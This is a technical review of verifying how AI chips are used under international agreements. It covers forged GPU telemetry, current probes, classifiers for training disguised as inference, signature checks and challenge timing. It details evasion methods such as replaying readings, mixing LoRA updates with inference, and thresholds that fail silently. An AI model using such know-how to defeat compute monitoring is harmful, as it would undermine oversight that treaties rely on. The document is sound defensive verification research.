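### Whether the readings can be trusted

The operator controls the software that reports the counters, which is a more basic problem than any of these disguises. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator could invent values, or record the readings from a permitted job and replay them while a hidden job runs. A better classifier would not help, because the readings it receives would look like permitted work.

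The accuracy of unfalsified readings is also in some doubt. Kimpson and colleagues note that Nvidia's documentation gives an error margin, of 5 per cent, only for power readings on Fermi and Kepler, two generations of chips from the early 2010s. It gives no figure for the A100's energy counter. Rahman and Tajdari checked one desktop computer's power readings against a smart plug at the wall. For undisguised work, each additional watt the GPU reported corresponded to 0.97 watts at the plug, although individual readings typically differed from a line fitted to the data by about 38 watts.

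The plug also measured a rise in power that the GPU's counters had missed. Several of the disguises kept the computer's main processor busy, and the power the computer drew beyond the GPU's reported figure went from about 70 or 80 watts to between 180 and 230. A verifier with its own meter could notice such a discrepancy. It might also catch crude forgeries, such as a record that shows the chip idling while the server draws full power, but a forged record with the right total would pass.

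To rely on the counters alone, a verifier would need hardware that gives three guarantees. First, the monitoring program must read the values from a part of the chip that the operator's software can't alter. Second, the chip must sign each reading with a secret key built into the hardware, so that nobody can change the values on the way to the verifier. The signature should also cover a fresh random number from the verifier, so that the operator can't replay old readings. Third, the hardware must prove that the monitoring program is the agreed version, and not one that labels everything as inference.

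The operator also has physical access to the chip, so these protections would have to survive someone opening the server. Petrie and Aarne propose an auditable processor that monitors the chip and a secure enclosure around both. They argue that for checking compliance, the enclosure only has to show signs of tampering, because nobody could then tamper with many chips unnoticed. To prevent a country from openly breaking the agreement, the enclosure would have to disable the chip permanently before an attacker got around the controls.

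Some chips already have secure boot, which allows them to run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. A firmware update would be among the quickest ways to add monitoring to chips already in use. But Petrie and Aarne warn that secure boot does not fully resist physical attacks, and that outside auditors would find it hard to check the firmware on a proprietary chip. Each country would in effect have to trust the manufacturer, which is difficult if the manufacturer is based in the rival country.

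Building the protection into the chip would be more secure but slower. Petrie and Aarne estimated in April 2025 that it would take one to four years to add it to all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stopped being useful for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work. Separate devices fitted to existing chips would be quicker to introduce but easier for an operator to disconnect.

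The complete system does not exist yet. Rahman and Tajdari say their results turn the problem of detecting training into one of hardware security, and they end by asking whether anyone can build the hardware. In September 2026 Gargiulo and Kulp were still calling for research into protected readings and signed channels. Other researchers avoid relying on the chip's own reports. Some put a probe on its power cable, while others, as in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), measure how long it takes to complete a set task.

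## Classifying work from a current probe outside the chip

A probe on the GPU's power cable avoids the problem of forged counters. The verifier owns the probe, and Kimpson and colleagues point out that its readings reach the verifier without passing through any chip or software the operator controls. In September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp published the main test of whether such readings are enough to recognise training, including when the operator has disguised it.

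### How the coil senses current

Their probe is a Rogowski coil, a long, thin winding of copper wire around a flexible, non-magnetic core. The loop opens at one end, so an inspector can wrap it around a cable without cutting anything. Current in the cable creates a magnetic field around it. When the current changes, the field changes too, and this induces a voltage in the winding. Ray and Hewson (2000), in *High Performance Rogowski Current Transducers*, give the relationship as

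E = H × dI/dt,

where E is the voltage, dI/dt is the rate at which the current changes, and H is a constant that depends on how densely the coil is wound and how thick it is. One typical coil in their paper has an H of 18 billionths of a volt-second per ampere. If the current in the cable rises by 10 amperes in a thousandth of a second, this coil produces 0.18 millivolts. The same rise in a millionth of a second produces a thousand times as much.

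A circuit called an integrator then adds up the voltage over time to recover the shape of the current. A steady current induces no voltage, however large, so the probe can't detect it. The probe also misses very slow changes. They induce such small voltages that the integrator would amplify its own noise and drift along with the signal, so designers reduce its sensitivity below a chosen frequency. For Gargiulo and Kulp's probe, that frequency is 34 Hz.

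A training step often takes about a second, so the rise and fall in current over each step is far below this limit. The probe can still detect the steps indirectly, because the fast ripple in the current weakens during the optimizer update. A program can measure the ripple's strength every few milliseconds, and this measure, called the *envelope*, rises and falls with each step.

Other sensors do register steady current. *Current Sensor Integration Issues with Wide-Bandgap Power Converters* (Parsa Sirat and Parkhideh, 2023) compares the main types. Hall-effect sensors measure the magnetic field itself, but most respond too slowly to follow changes anywhere near 100 kHz, and temperature and nearby magnetic fields can distort their readings. A shunt resistor captures both steady and fast-changing current, but an engineer has to insert it into the circuit, where it wastes power and heats up.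 To measure a chip's total energy use as well as identify its type of work, a verifier could pair a Rogowski coil with a Hall-effect sensor.

### Recognising training on one H200

The H200 that Gargiulo and Kulp tested belongs to Amodo Design, which hosts GPUs fitted with sensors for security research. The researchers made ten five-second recordings of each workload at about 10 million readings per second.

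Each of the seventeen language models ran in four ways: inference, full fine-tuning (which updates all the weights), LoRA, and gradient accumulation, in which the chip processes several small batches before each optimizer update. This produced 680 recordings. The researchers used the same batch size for training and inference on each model, so that only the task differed. They also made sure every training recording contained at least one complete update. A verifier who recorded a slower training run for five seconds might miss the update.

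Another 250 recordings cover 25 non-AI workloads. One is an idle chip, and most of the others are a single operation repeated in a loop, such as sorting, copying memory or computing a Fourier transform. These workloads are much simpler than a real weather simulation, so they are weak evidence of how well the classifier would classify one.

The classifier reduces each recording to 30 features, none of which depends on the signal's overall strength. Twenty-two describe how the signal's power is distributed across frequencies from 20 Hz to 8 MHz. The other eight describe the signal's envelope, for example how regularly it repeats and how much of the time the chip is quiet. Two random forests then use these features. The first classifies the work as AI or non-AI, and the second classifies AI work as training or inference.

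To test the classifier on unfamiliar models, Gargiulo and Kulp divided the models into five groups, trained it on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every group. It labelled 97 per cent of the recordings correctly. Labelling every recording "training" would have scored 55 per cent, because 510 of the 930 recordings are of training.

They also report an F1 score of 0.955. For each class, F1 combines the share of its recordings that the classifier identifies with the share of the classifier's labels for that class that are correct. The reported score is an average that weights all three classes equally, even though there are three times as many recordings of training as of inference. It is slightly lower than the accuracy, which suggests that the classifier did a little worse on inference and non-AI work, and some of those mistakes would be false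 alarms.

The classifier doesn't need such a fast sensor, at least for undisguised work. The researchers simulated slower sensors by reducing the number of readings, and accuracy was 94.6 per cent at about 38,000 readings per second. It was 92.1 per cent at twice that rate, so differences of two or three points may be noise. A slower sensor would make monitoring much more practical. If each reading takes two bytes, the full rate produces about 1.7 terabytes per GPU per day, while 38,000 readings per second produces less than 7 gigabytes.

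### Training in disguise

The researchers then acted as an operator who controls all the software on the GPU, while the verifier sees only the signal from the power cable. They ran four strategies for disguising training as inference, each on all seventeen models, which gave another 680 recordings. They then measured how often three versions of the detector detected the disguised training. The first version was trained only on the 930 ordinary recordings. The second was also trained on three of the four strategies and tested on the fourth. The third was trained on all four strategies but tested on a model left out of its training data.

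| Class of strategy | Detection by a detector trained on ordinary work only | Detection with the strategy held out | Detection with the model held out | Loss of training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the optimizer update | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Slowing the training down | 74–92% | 100% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing full training steps with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% | 48–56% |
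| Mixing LoRA updates with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% | 34–69% |
| The same, with an added test for the update | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% | 34–69% |

The detection ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals based on variation among the seventeen models. The speed loss is the drop in training tokens per second compared with full fine-tuning, and the paper lists it for four of the models.

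The detector caught three of the four disguise strategies at least 99 per cent of the time, even when the strategy being tested was left out of its training data. Breaking up the update failed completely as a disguise, even against the detector trained without any disguised examples. Either the pieces of the update remain recognisable, or the backward pass is enough to identify the work as training.

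Mixing LoRA updates with inference was much better at evading detection. The detector caught 86 to 100 per cent of these recordings when it had examples of the strategy but not the model, and 48 to 88 per cent when it had examples of the model but not the strategy. A verifier can prepare for new models by recording more of them, but the operator chooses the strategy and may use one the verifier has not recorded.

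The LoRA update is hard to find because it takes up only about 1 per cent of the recording, or 50 milliseconds, while the forest's features describe the whole five seconds. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a separate test that looks for the update itself. It finds the quietest 20 milliseconds of the envelope and compares them with the typical level:

depth of dip = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ median).

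The result is close to 0 for a steady signal and was typically about 0.68 for the disguised LoRA recordings. The detector raises an alarm above a threshold between 0.32 and 0.47, depending on the version. Brief idling also causes a deep dip, but high-frequency noise then dominates the remaining signal, so the test counts a dip only if more than half of the signal's power during it is below 10 kHz. With this addition, the detector caught at least 98 per cent of the LoRA recordings without having trained on any of them.

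That figure probably overstates how well the detector would handle a strategy the researchers had not seen. The forest was not trained on the LoRA disguise, but the researchers knew about it and designed the extra test around the trace it leaves. An operator who knew about the test would try to make that trace less distinct.

The test also causes false alarms. Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold so that none of their recordings of permitted work would trigger it. When they instead set it using some of the recordings and tested it on the rest, the false-alarm rate rose by 0.6 percentage points for the detector trained only on ordinary work and by 2.5 points for the one trained on other disguises. For a verifier checking 1,000 chips doing permitted work, an increase of 2.5 points means about 25 more false alarms each time it takes a five-second recording from every chip.

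The rate could be higher for a real chatbot, because the inference recordings contain only prefill. Memory speed limits both decode and the optimizer update, so a server that switches between prefill and decode might also produce dips. The study did not test whether the detector would misclassify these dips as training.

### What the disguise costs

The four disguise strategies reduced training speed by between 28 and 69 per cent. To finish a run in the same time, the operator would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips. The LoRA figures understate the slowdown in one respect, because they are measured against full fine-tuning, which is generally much slower than ordinary LoRA.

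A company that already serves a chatbot would lose less by concealing training this way. In the experiments, the inference that concealed the training had no other purpose. If it answered real customers instead, the company would still train more slowly, but the chip time spent on inference would earn revenue.

Some operators may also accept a performance penalty. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload verification*, a 2026 forum post, argues that such a penalty deters people who are trying to make money but not those preparing for catastrophic misuse, who "can pay and they can wait". The post suggests that only measures such as chip registries, location checks and remote kill switches may work against people preparing for such misuse. A government in an arms race might be unable to accept the delay, even if it could afford the expense.

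### Compared with the chip's own counters

The strongest argument for measuring outside the chip is that an operator who can't touch the probe has to change what the chip physically does to fool it, and every disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp tried made training slower. By contrast, an operator can forge telemetry without changing the job.

The evidence that the probe is also better at detecting disguised work is weaker. On the hardest unfamiliar disguise, a mixture of LoRA and inference in both studies, the probe's detection rate was 48 to 88 per cent before the extra test, against 43 per cent for Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier. But Rahman and Tajdari designed their mixture with full knowledge of the classifier, and Gargiulo and Kulp describe no such tuning. Gargiulo and Kulp attribute the improvement to the probe's higher sampling rate and stress that the probe needs only five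 seconds of data. On familiar work, however, the telemetry classifier was almost as accurate with five-second windows as with longer ones.

The probe is faster than the telemetry, but it supplies one signal instead of nine and gives no direct information about memory use, temperature or traffic between the GPU and the rest of the server. It does not measure voltage or steady current, so it cannot give the chip's total energy use. It also misses some of the changing current. Kimpson, who used the same type of probe on the same model of GPU, notes that the card draws some of its power through its slot in the server, where the coil does not reach.

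The greatest practical obstacle is access, because somebody has to open each server and fit a probe to each GPU. Gargiulo and Kulp think the regulator would probably also have to monitor the site continuously. Kimpson and colleagues think real agreements will rarely allow such close access to the hardware, so they studied meters on a building's power supply instead.

The classifier has also not yet been shown to work on any other chip, even a second H200, because all 1,610 recordings come from one H200. Gargiulo and Kulp are encouraged by how well the telemetry classifier carried over to new GPU models, but fast ripples in the current may depend more on the circuitry around the chip than once-a-second readings do. The recordings also lack the communication pauses that occur when many GPUs train together. Such pauses might make training easier to recognise, but nobody has yet tested this with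 a probe.

In November 2026, Kimpson made the first outside check of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers by running them on new recordings. A version trained on disguises and one trained without them often gave different results.

### Adding other sensors

Rahman is also moving from telemetry to external sensors, citing the risk of forged telemetry. Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* describes a plan to build a test rig with six RTX 3090s, a consumer graphics card from 2020, then rerun the telemetry study's experiments and run new ones. Manifund, a website where donors fund research and charitable projects, has approved the plan, but no results have appeared yet.

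Most of the itemised budget of about $13,100 is for the computers, and only about $1,900 is for sensors and the equipment to mount and read them. The list includes one Rogowski coil at $150, twelve Hall-effect sensors at $5 each, a thermal camera, temperature sensors, and microphones, one of them ultrasonic. The Hall-effect sensors could measure the steady current that the coil misses. But heat and magnetic fields both follow from the chip's power draw, so the extra sensors may provide less independent evidence than one would expect from their number.

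The choice of GPU will limit what the rig can show about data centres. In the telemetry study, classifiers trained on a consumer card often did no better than chance on data-centre chips, and the same may be true of classifiers trained on current, heat or sound.

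## Checking a chip against recordings of declared work

The telemetry and current-probe classifiers learn from examples of training, and both do worst on disguises missing from those examples. A verifier doesn't need such examples to check whether a chip is running the work its operator declared. If the operator declares a chatbot, the verifier records the current of a chip while it serves that chatbot, and later compares new measurements with the recordings. Kimpson, who calls this method a *signature check*, tested it with a probe outside the chip in November 2026 and knew of no earlier test. The recorded jobs are *reference workloads*, and the recordings together are the *reference*.

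### Why hidden work is easier to catch this way

Hidden training can get past a classifier that looks for training by resembling any other kind of work, such as inference on any model, a physics simulation or video processing. It can pass a signature check only by resembling the particular jobs that the operator declared, as they appear on that chip. Scher and Thiergart, who proposed the method in 2024, expected this much narrower target to make signature checks plausibly effective even against a capable state.

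The verifier also doesn't have to foresee how the operator might cheat. Engineers use the same principle to screen electronic parts for tampering. In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) fitted a detector only to the power draw of untampered microcontrollers, because an inspector may have few or no examples of the tampering they need to find. Any part that departs from the normal pattern gets a closer examination.

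This check works only if undeclared jobs are forbidden. On an ordinary computer network, people constantly do new and harmless things, so a detector of unusual behaviour raises many false alarms. Kimpson argues that an agreement can avoid this problem by requiring the operator to declare every workload, which makes any undeclared workload a breach. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes such declarations in its article on verifying how chips are used.

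The disadvantage is that an alarm shows only that the chip ran something undeclared, which may or may not be training. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI work on the monitored chip, the signature check was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time, and it scored that work no differently from training. It also flagged a run that did all the arithmetic of training but discarded every update, so that no model was trained. Under an agreement that restricts only training, the verifier would have to investigate many alarms that turn out to be harmless.

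### Whose chips to record

Scher and Thiergart propose making the recordings in the operator's own data centre. Inspectors would get temporary access to the code and watch the operator run its most common permitted workloads, while recording signals such as power draw and network traffic. They would use the recordings to build a detector. After that, they would need to see the code again only if the signals stopped matching the recordings or the operator introduced a new kind of workload.

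A signature in this scheme could be quite specific. One of their examples is inference with a 70-billion-weight Llama model in 8-bit precision on a cluster of 128 H100s. They expect a large share of AI chips to be serving a few models at any time, either the best ones or those that offer the best value, so a short list of signatures might cover most of a data centre's chips.

Their main reason for recording on site is that a detector built elsewhere would face unfamiliar software and models, and perhaps unfamiliar chips. The operator could also adjust its chips' activity to evade the detector. In their hypothetical example, training uses 40 per cent of a chip's peak speed and inference uses 20 per cent. An operator that slowed its training to match inference would need twice as many chips or twice as much time, which a government might accept.

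Their optimism that workloads have stable signatures rested on studies of supercomputers. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2020), Copos and Peisert identified programs that nobody was trying to hide from the power draw of a computing rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Up to 97 per cent of their identifications were correct, and they found up to 95 per cent of the runs they were looking for.

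Even temporary access is a serious intrusion. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site and have limited contact with their own country until the secrets they had seen were out of date, which could take from a few months to a couple of years. Inspectors would not need to read customers' messages, because questions about sport should produce much the same signal as questions about cybersecurity. That assumption needs testing, because experiments with artificial matrices have found that changing the numbers in a matrix can alter a GPU's power draw considerably. Two ordinary prompts probably differ much less than those matrices, though. Inspectors may also find it hard to confirm that the code they are reading is the code that is running.

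Baker and colleagues would avoid that last problem by having the verifier run the declared workloads itself, on similar chips in a small, physically secured cluster. The operator then cannot run other work during the recording. But the operator has to allow its model and code into the cluster, and signatures recorded on the verifier's chips have to be valid for the operator's chips too. Baker and colleagues also warn that a manufacturer could have built hidden changes into the verifier's chips. They suggest that the operator might instead calculate the expected signature from a mathematical model of the workload.

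How well workload signatures carry over between AI chips is uncertain. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel re-identified individual GPUs by their physical characteristics, with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests. Some of the differences that distinguish chips might also affect a workload's signature, although the researchers did not test this.

Work on simpler processors is more encouraging. In *Exploiting Per-Core Leakage*, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) designed a monitor that learns normal behaviour from one device's electromagnetic emissions and then checks other devices of the same type. They built a prototype for the Raspberry Pi 4B, a small, cheap computer. But they assumed a fixed clock speed and a device with one unchanging purpose, whereas a data-centre GPU keeps changing its clock speed and may run many different jobs in a day.

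### Dividing the reference into segments

A long job rarely runs exactly the same way twice, because inputs vary in length, the chip schedules its work differently, and other jobs interfere. A single recording of a whole job is therefore a poor reference. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cuts the recording into short segments, usually single kernels (the small programs that make up a GPU job), and checks each one separately.

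A tiny marker program runs before and after each kernel so that the monitor can find the kernel's boundaries. The marker performs a type of memory operation that is rare in ordinary work, so it stands out in the GPU's performance counters. It can also transmit details such as the size of the input, which the monitor uses to select the right recording for comparison. A segment matches if its correlation with the recording is above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The monitor raises an alarm at the fourth mismatch in a row.

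Almusaddar and colleagues tested the method on two Nvidia GPUs, the V100 and the RTX 4060, against four kinds of attack, including ones that redirected a program to malicious code or removed layers from a neural network. For each kind, the average detection rate was between 95 and 100 per cent, and the average false-alarm rate was between 2 and 9 per cent. The method did worst on very short kernels, because the counters produced too few readings to compare. For one sorting program, the detection rate was 87 per cent and the false-alarm rate was 25 per cent.

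ShadowScope protects an honest owner from an intruder, so it relies on the counters being accurate and the software placing its markers correctly. An operator hiding work controls the software that reports the counters and places the markers. When Almusaddar and colleagues ran other programs alongside an image-recognition network, average similarity to the reference fell only from 0.98 to 0.90, where 1 means identical. They saw this tolerance as a strength, because a busy GPU should not cause constant false alarms. A verifier would want a second job to lower the similarity sharply, since that job might be the hidden training.

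Segments would still be useful with an external probe. The verifier could record each part of a service once and accept the parts in any order, instead of recording every possible sequence of requests. Kimpson's signature check does roughly this by judging each five-second window separately.

### The test on one H200

Kimpson used the same type of probe and GPU as Gargiulo and Kulp. The digitiser took about 200,000 readings per second, a fiftieth of the rate in their study. Kimpson made continuous recordings totalling 23.4 hours, instead of isolated five-second ones, so that training could start and stop in the middle of permitted work as it might in a real data centre. Every AI workload used the same small language model, with 168 million weights.

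The declared work was prefill, decode and idling. The prohibited work was ordinary training and five classes of disguised training, which included alternating training with declared inference, running both on the chip at once, and changing the training's timing or power. The program represented each five-second window with 25 features adapted from Gargiulo and Kulp's.

The detector is an *isolation forest*, an algorithm for finding unusual data. It builds 500 trees, each of which splits the recorded windows again and again at random values of randomly chosen features until it has separated individual windows from one another. A window in a crowded region takes many splits to separate, while an unusual one takes few. The standard score is

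s = 2^(−h/c),

where h is the average number of splits that a window needs and c is the average expected for a sample of that size. A window that needs the expected number scores 0.5, and the score approaches 1 for one that separates almost at once. Kimpson fitted the forest to less than an hour of declared work: two recordings of decode and one each of prefill and idling. It learned nothing from training or non-AI work. This reverses the design of the one-class model in *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, which learned only from training.

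The verifier still has to decide how high a score must be to count as suspicious. Kimpson took one new recording of decode and one of idling, both made on a different day, and set the threshold τ at the 95th percentile of their windows' scores, so 5 per cent of those windows score above it. The threshold was 0.629, the score of a window that needs only about two-thirds of the expected number of splits.

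With this threshold, the signature check flagged every window in which training and inference ran on the chip at once, and at least 99.9 per cent of the windows for each of the other classes of disguise. Those rates cover only windows that contained at least one complete training step, and they come from recordings that Kimpson used while developing the method. Although the forest was not fitted to the training workloads in those recordings, the rates are less independent than the results from a later day reserved for testing.

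On the test day, Kimpson ran the check as a continuous monitor. A new five-second window began every second. An alarm started when three of five consecutive windows were above the threshold, and ended after five in a row were below it. The recordings alternated declared inference with 192 episodes of training, which lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. Four episodes were cut short by the end of a recording, and the monitor detected all of the other 188. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, close to the shortest that the three-window rule allows.

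In 47 of those episodes, the alarm was already on when training began, probably because it had stayed on from the previous episode. Kimpson counted these as detected but left them out of the median delay. None of the test-day episodes ran training and inference at once, so the only evidence for detecting training disguised this way comes from the development recordings, which had one run at each of three shares of training.

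The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The chip served requests for only 0.475 hours, all of it decode, and the monitor raised no false alarms in that time. Such a short recording is statistically consistent with anywhere from zero to 6.3 false alarms an hour, or up to about 150 a day for a chip that serves requests around the clock. The test day included no declared prefill, the phase most easily confused with training.

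The results did not depend much on the exact rules. All 188 episodes still raised an alarm when Kimpson moved the threshold from the 95th percentile to others between the 90th and the 99th, or varied the number of flagged windows required from two out of three to five out of five. But the margin was small. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The lowest score from the hidden run most like declared work was 0.658. Kimpson estimated that chance differences between the threshold recordings could have put the threshold as high as 0.641, which would have left a gap of only 0.017.

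### Labelled classifiers on the same recordings

Kimpson also ran labelled classifiers, which learn from examples of both permitted and prohibited work. They were two-stage random forests like Gargiulo and Kulp's. Some learned from Kimpson's main recordings, one from separate recordings that followed Gargiulo and Kulp's design, and two from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings. The table compares them on the hidden run that most resembled declared work.

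| Detector | Examples it learned from | Hidden training flagged | Declared decode flagged | Declared prefill flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Declared work only | 100% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Classifier, same recordings | Declared work, ordinary training, other disguises, non-AI work | 100% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Classifier, same recordings, no disguises | Declared work, ordinary training, non-AI work | 100% | 5.3% | Not reported |
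| Classifier, separate recordings on the same GPU | Training, inference, non-AI work | 0.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp's, no disguises | Training, inference, non-AI work | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp's, with disguises | The same, with four disguises added | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The prefill figures for the signature check and the first classifier are probably too favourable, because both detectors were trained on the same prefill recording.

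The classifier that had learned from the monitored chip and its declared work did nearly as well as the signature check. It also detected all 188 episodes on the test day. It raised no false alarms while the chip was idle, but three during the short period of serving. Its worst result was on training with altered timing, where it flagged 76 per cent of the windows in one run. Its threshold was also fragile because almost all declared windows scored exactly zero. As a result, once the first stage had identified a window as AI work, a vote for training from just one of the 500 trees in the second stage was enough to flag it.

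The advantage of a signature check is that the verifier can prepare it without collecting examples of training or disguises. These results do not show that it detects more training than a well-prepared classifier. The table shows a larger difference between detectors that had learned from the declared work and those that had not. Adding disguises to Gargiulo and Kulp's examples made their classifier catch the hidden run, but it then labeled every window of declared prefill as training. With either version, the verifier cannot tell in advance whether the classifier will miss training or raise false alarms on a new workload.

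Differences in equipment may explain some of the poor results. Kimpson's sensor was slower than Gargiulo and Kulp's, and its digitiser lacked a filter to remove frequencies too high for it to record properly. When Kimpson applied the same processing to Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings, accuracy was 91 per cent, compared with their reported 97 per cent.

### Loud and silent failure

A signature check depends on its reference, which in Kimpson's design has two parts. The *fit* is the set of recordings that the forest learns from. The *threshold set* is a separate set of recordings that determines how high a score must be to raise an alarm. Kimpson removed some of the declared work from one or both parts and reran the monitor on the same test-day recordings.

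| Fit | Threshold set | Threshold | Training alongside inference | The 188 training episodes | Declared idling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idling | Decode, idling | 0.629 | 100% flagged | All detected | One false alarm |
| Decode | Decode | 0.569 | 100% flagged | 164 began with an alarm already on | In alarm 99.97% of the time |
| Decode | Decode, idling | 0.786 | 0% flagged | All missed | No alarms |

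If inspectors record only decode for both parts, the monitor is in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time that the chip is idle. Kimpson calls this a *loud* failure. The monitor is useless, but the verifier can see that something is wrong and go back to record the missing work.

The failure is silent if the threshold set includes idling but the data used to fit the forest does not. The forest then gives idle windows very high scores. These windows make up half of the threshold set, so the 95th percentile falls among their scores, and the threshold rises from 0.569 to 0.786. Hidden training scores below that, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so the verifier could not have distinguished it from a working monitor by its alarms alone.

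The higher threshold also hid another mistake, the omission of prefill from both parts of the reference. The monitor flagged every prefill window with the lower threshold but none with the higher one. An inspector could make such a mistake in good faith, for example by carefully recording the busy chatbot for the fit and then leaving the sensor running overnight to collect the threshold set. Training that runs while the verifier is recording can also blind the monitor without setting off any alarms.

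### Making the recordings trustworthy

Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recordings and ensure that the operator cannot train during them. Kimpson's experiment did not test how to do this, because its reference came from honest runs. Two possibilities are the temporary code access described by Scher and Thiergart and the secured cluster described by Baker and colleagues. A classifier built elsewhere might screen the recordings for signs of training, but the version of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier that detects disguised training would reject all honest prefill.

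The recordings should also cover several days. Kimpson built small references, each from about four minutes of one decode run, using runs from three different days. On average, these flagged 11 per cent of the rest of their own run but 29 per cent of decode from the other days. The full reference was more stable and flagged only 5 of 850 decode windows recorded over five days, although some of those windows were used to build it. All five were the first window of a run, so the check may be less reliable when a chip switches from one job to another. The check was also less consistent on idle windows, flagging 9 per cent of those in the threshold set but only 0.1 per cent of those from the day before.

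Researchers usually test a detector on unseen attacks. Kimpson's results show the verifier should also test it on new recordings of each declared workload. If prefill is missing from the reference, a new prefill recording will usually raise an alarm and expose the gap. This test fails if something else has pushed the alarm threshold too high, so the verifier also needs *positive controls*, known training runs that should set off the alarm.

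The monitor with the complete reference flagged all the ordinary training that Kimpson used as a control, while the silent monitor flagged only 0.17 per cent of it, so a single control run would have exposed the fault. But ordinary training is very unlike declared work, and a monitor may still flag it after it has stopped detecting training mixed with inference. Kimpson concludes that a control has to be as close to the reference as the hidden work the verifier hopes to catch. The verifier can therefore build the detector for the signature check without considering disguises, but has to consider some to confirm that it works. The controls must also run on the operator's chips, so an agreement that prohibits training would need an exception for them.

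Arms-control researchers have faced a similar problem with nuclear warheads. Treaties between the United States and Russia have counted warheads indirectly, through the missiles and bombers that carry them. *Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Yan and Glaser, 2015) explains that future treaties may require inspectors to confirm that an individual warhead is genuine without learning how it is built.

An earlier conference version of their review, *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, describes two ways to do this. In the *attribute* approach, inspectors check a warhead for general properties, such as containing more than two kilograms of plutonium. This resembles a classifier that looks for general signs of training. In the *template* approach, inspectors measure a warhead's radiation and compare it with a recording from a warhead they already accept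 as genuine, much as in a signature check. Experts generally consider templates harder to cheat, and templates are best suited to checking many items of the same type. In one blind test, an American system based on this principle correctly distinguished 16 types of weapons and components.

Yan and Glaser consider the most fundamental difficulty with templates to be showing that the reference warhead is genuine. If it is a fake, other fakes will match it. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) explains that confidence in the reference comes from the situation in which inspectors find it. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) gives the example of inspectors arriving unannounced at a randomly chosen launch site and picking a warhead at random from a missile on active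 duty. A country is unlikely to keep fakes on missiles it relies on for its defence.

A verifier of AI chips could borrow part of this idea by choosing chips at random and recording them without notice while they serve real customers. The assurance would be weaker because an operator can change what a chip is running within seconds, whereas a warhead stays the same while inspectors set up their equipment. A chip serving real customers could also be running a second job. Random selection could therefore supplement inspection of the code but not replace it.

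### From three workloads to a data centre

Kimpson's declaration contained three workloads, all from one model of 168 million weights on one GPU. The Llama model in Scher and Thiergart's example is about 400 times as large and runs on 128 chips that communicate constantly. Kimpson recorded prefill and decode separately, but a commercial server switches between them as requests arrive and may process both together. The number of users and the length of their prompts also change through the day. A reference would have to cover these variations, because the monitor will treat any variation missing from the reference as undeclared work.

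The verifier therefore needs more reference recordings as more workloads are declared. A single isolation forest accepted all three of Kimpson's workloads, which suggests that each doesn't need its own detector, but nobody knows whether one would still work with hundreds. Each recording used to fit the detector widens the range of signals it accepts, and the gap between declared and hidden work was already small with three workloads. Companies also often release new models and change their serving software. In Scher and Thiergart's scheme, inspectors need access to the code again for every workload with a new signature, so they might have to be on site almost permanently where workloads change constantly.

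Agreements that permit some training are even harder to verify. If an operator may train models below a compute threshold, the verifier has to include that training in the reference recordings, and an undeclared run of the same kind could then pass as a declared one. The method works best on chips that the operator has agreed not to use for any training.

The disguises were also not designed to defeat this detector. An operator that knew how the check worked could keep adjusting its hidden work to match a declared job, and nobody has yet measured how well that would work or how much it would slow the training. The experiment also left out the mixture of LoRA and inference that was hardest to detect in both earlier studies, so the 99.9 per cent figure is not directly comparable with their worst results.

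Even a perfect match would not show how much useful work the chip had done. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility that an operator could complete a declared workload in fewer chip-hours than it claimed while preserving the workload's physical signature. The monitor would record the expected signal for the expected time, and the operator would have undeclared spare capacity.

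## Timing a known task to measure spare capacity

A verifier can also test for spare capacity directly by giving the chip a task of known difficulty, called a *challenge*, and timing the answer. A challenge is another kind of reference workload, but the chip has to run it on demand, whereas a signature check measures work the chip is already doing.

Take an invented example, a challenge that takes 10 seconds on a free chip. The operator declares that a chip is idle, but its answer takes 14 seconds. If the chip divided its time between the challenge and something else, the challenge got 10/14 of it, or about 71 per cent, and the other work got 29 per cent. In general, if a challenge takes t₀ on a free chip and t on the chip being tested, the share of the other work is

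1 − t₀/t.

The operator can't fake the answer to a challenge the way it could fake a counter reading, because finding the answer requires doing the computation. But Kimpson and colleagues point out that a proof of useful work gives only a lower bound on the work that the operator declares. Likewise, a correct answer to a challenge proves only that some chip did at least that much work. To put an upper limit on hidden work, the verifier has to subtract the challenge's work from the most the chip could have done in the same time, so it must know the chip's full speed.

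### A checksum with a deadline

The idea comes from software attestation, which tries to confirm that an untrusted computer is running the right program without relying on a secret key in its hardware. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) applied it to Nvidia's A100. The verifier sends the GPU a program and a random number. The program reads its own code in an order that depends on the random number, and combines what it reads into a checksum. If an intruder has altered the program, it will either return the wrong checksum or take longer, because it needs extra instructions to compute the right one.

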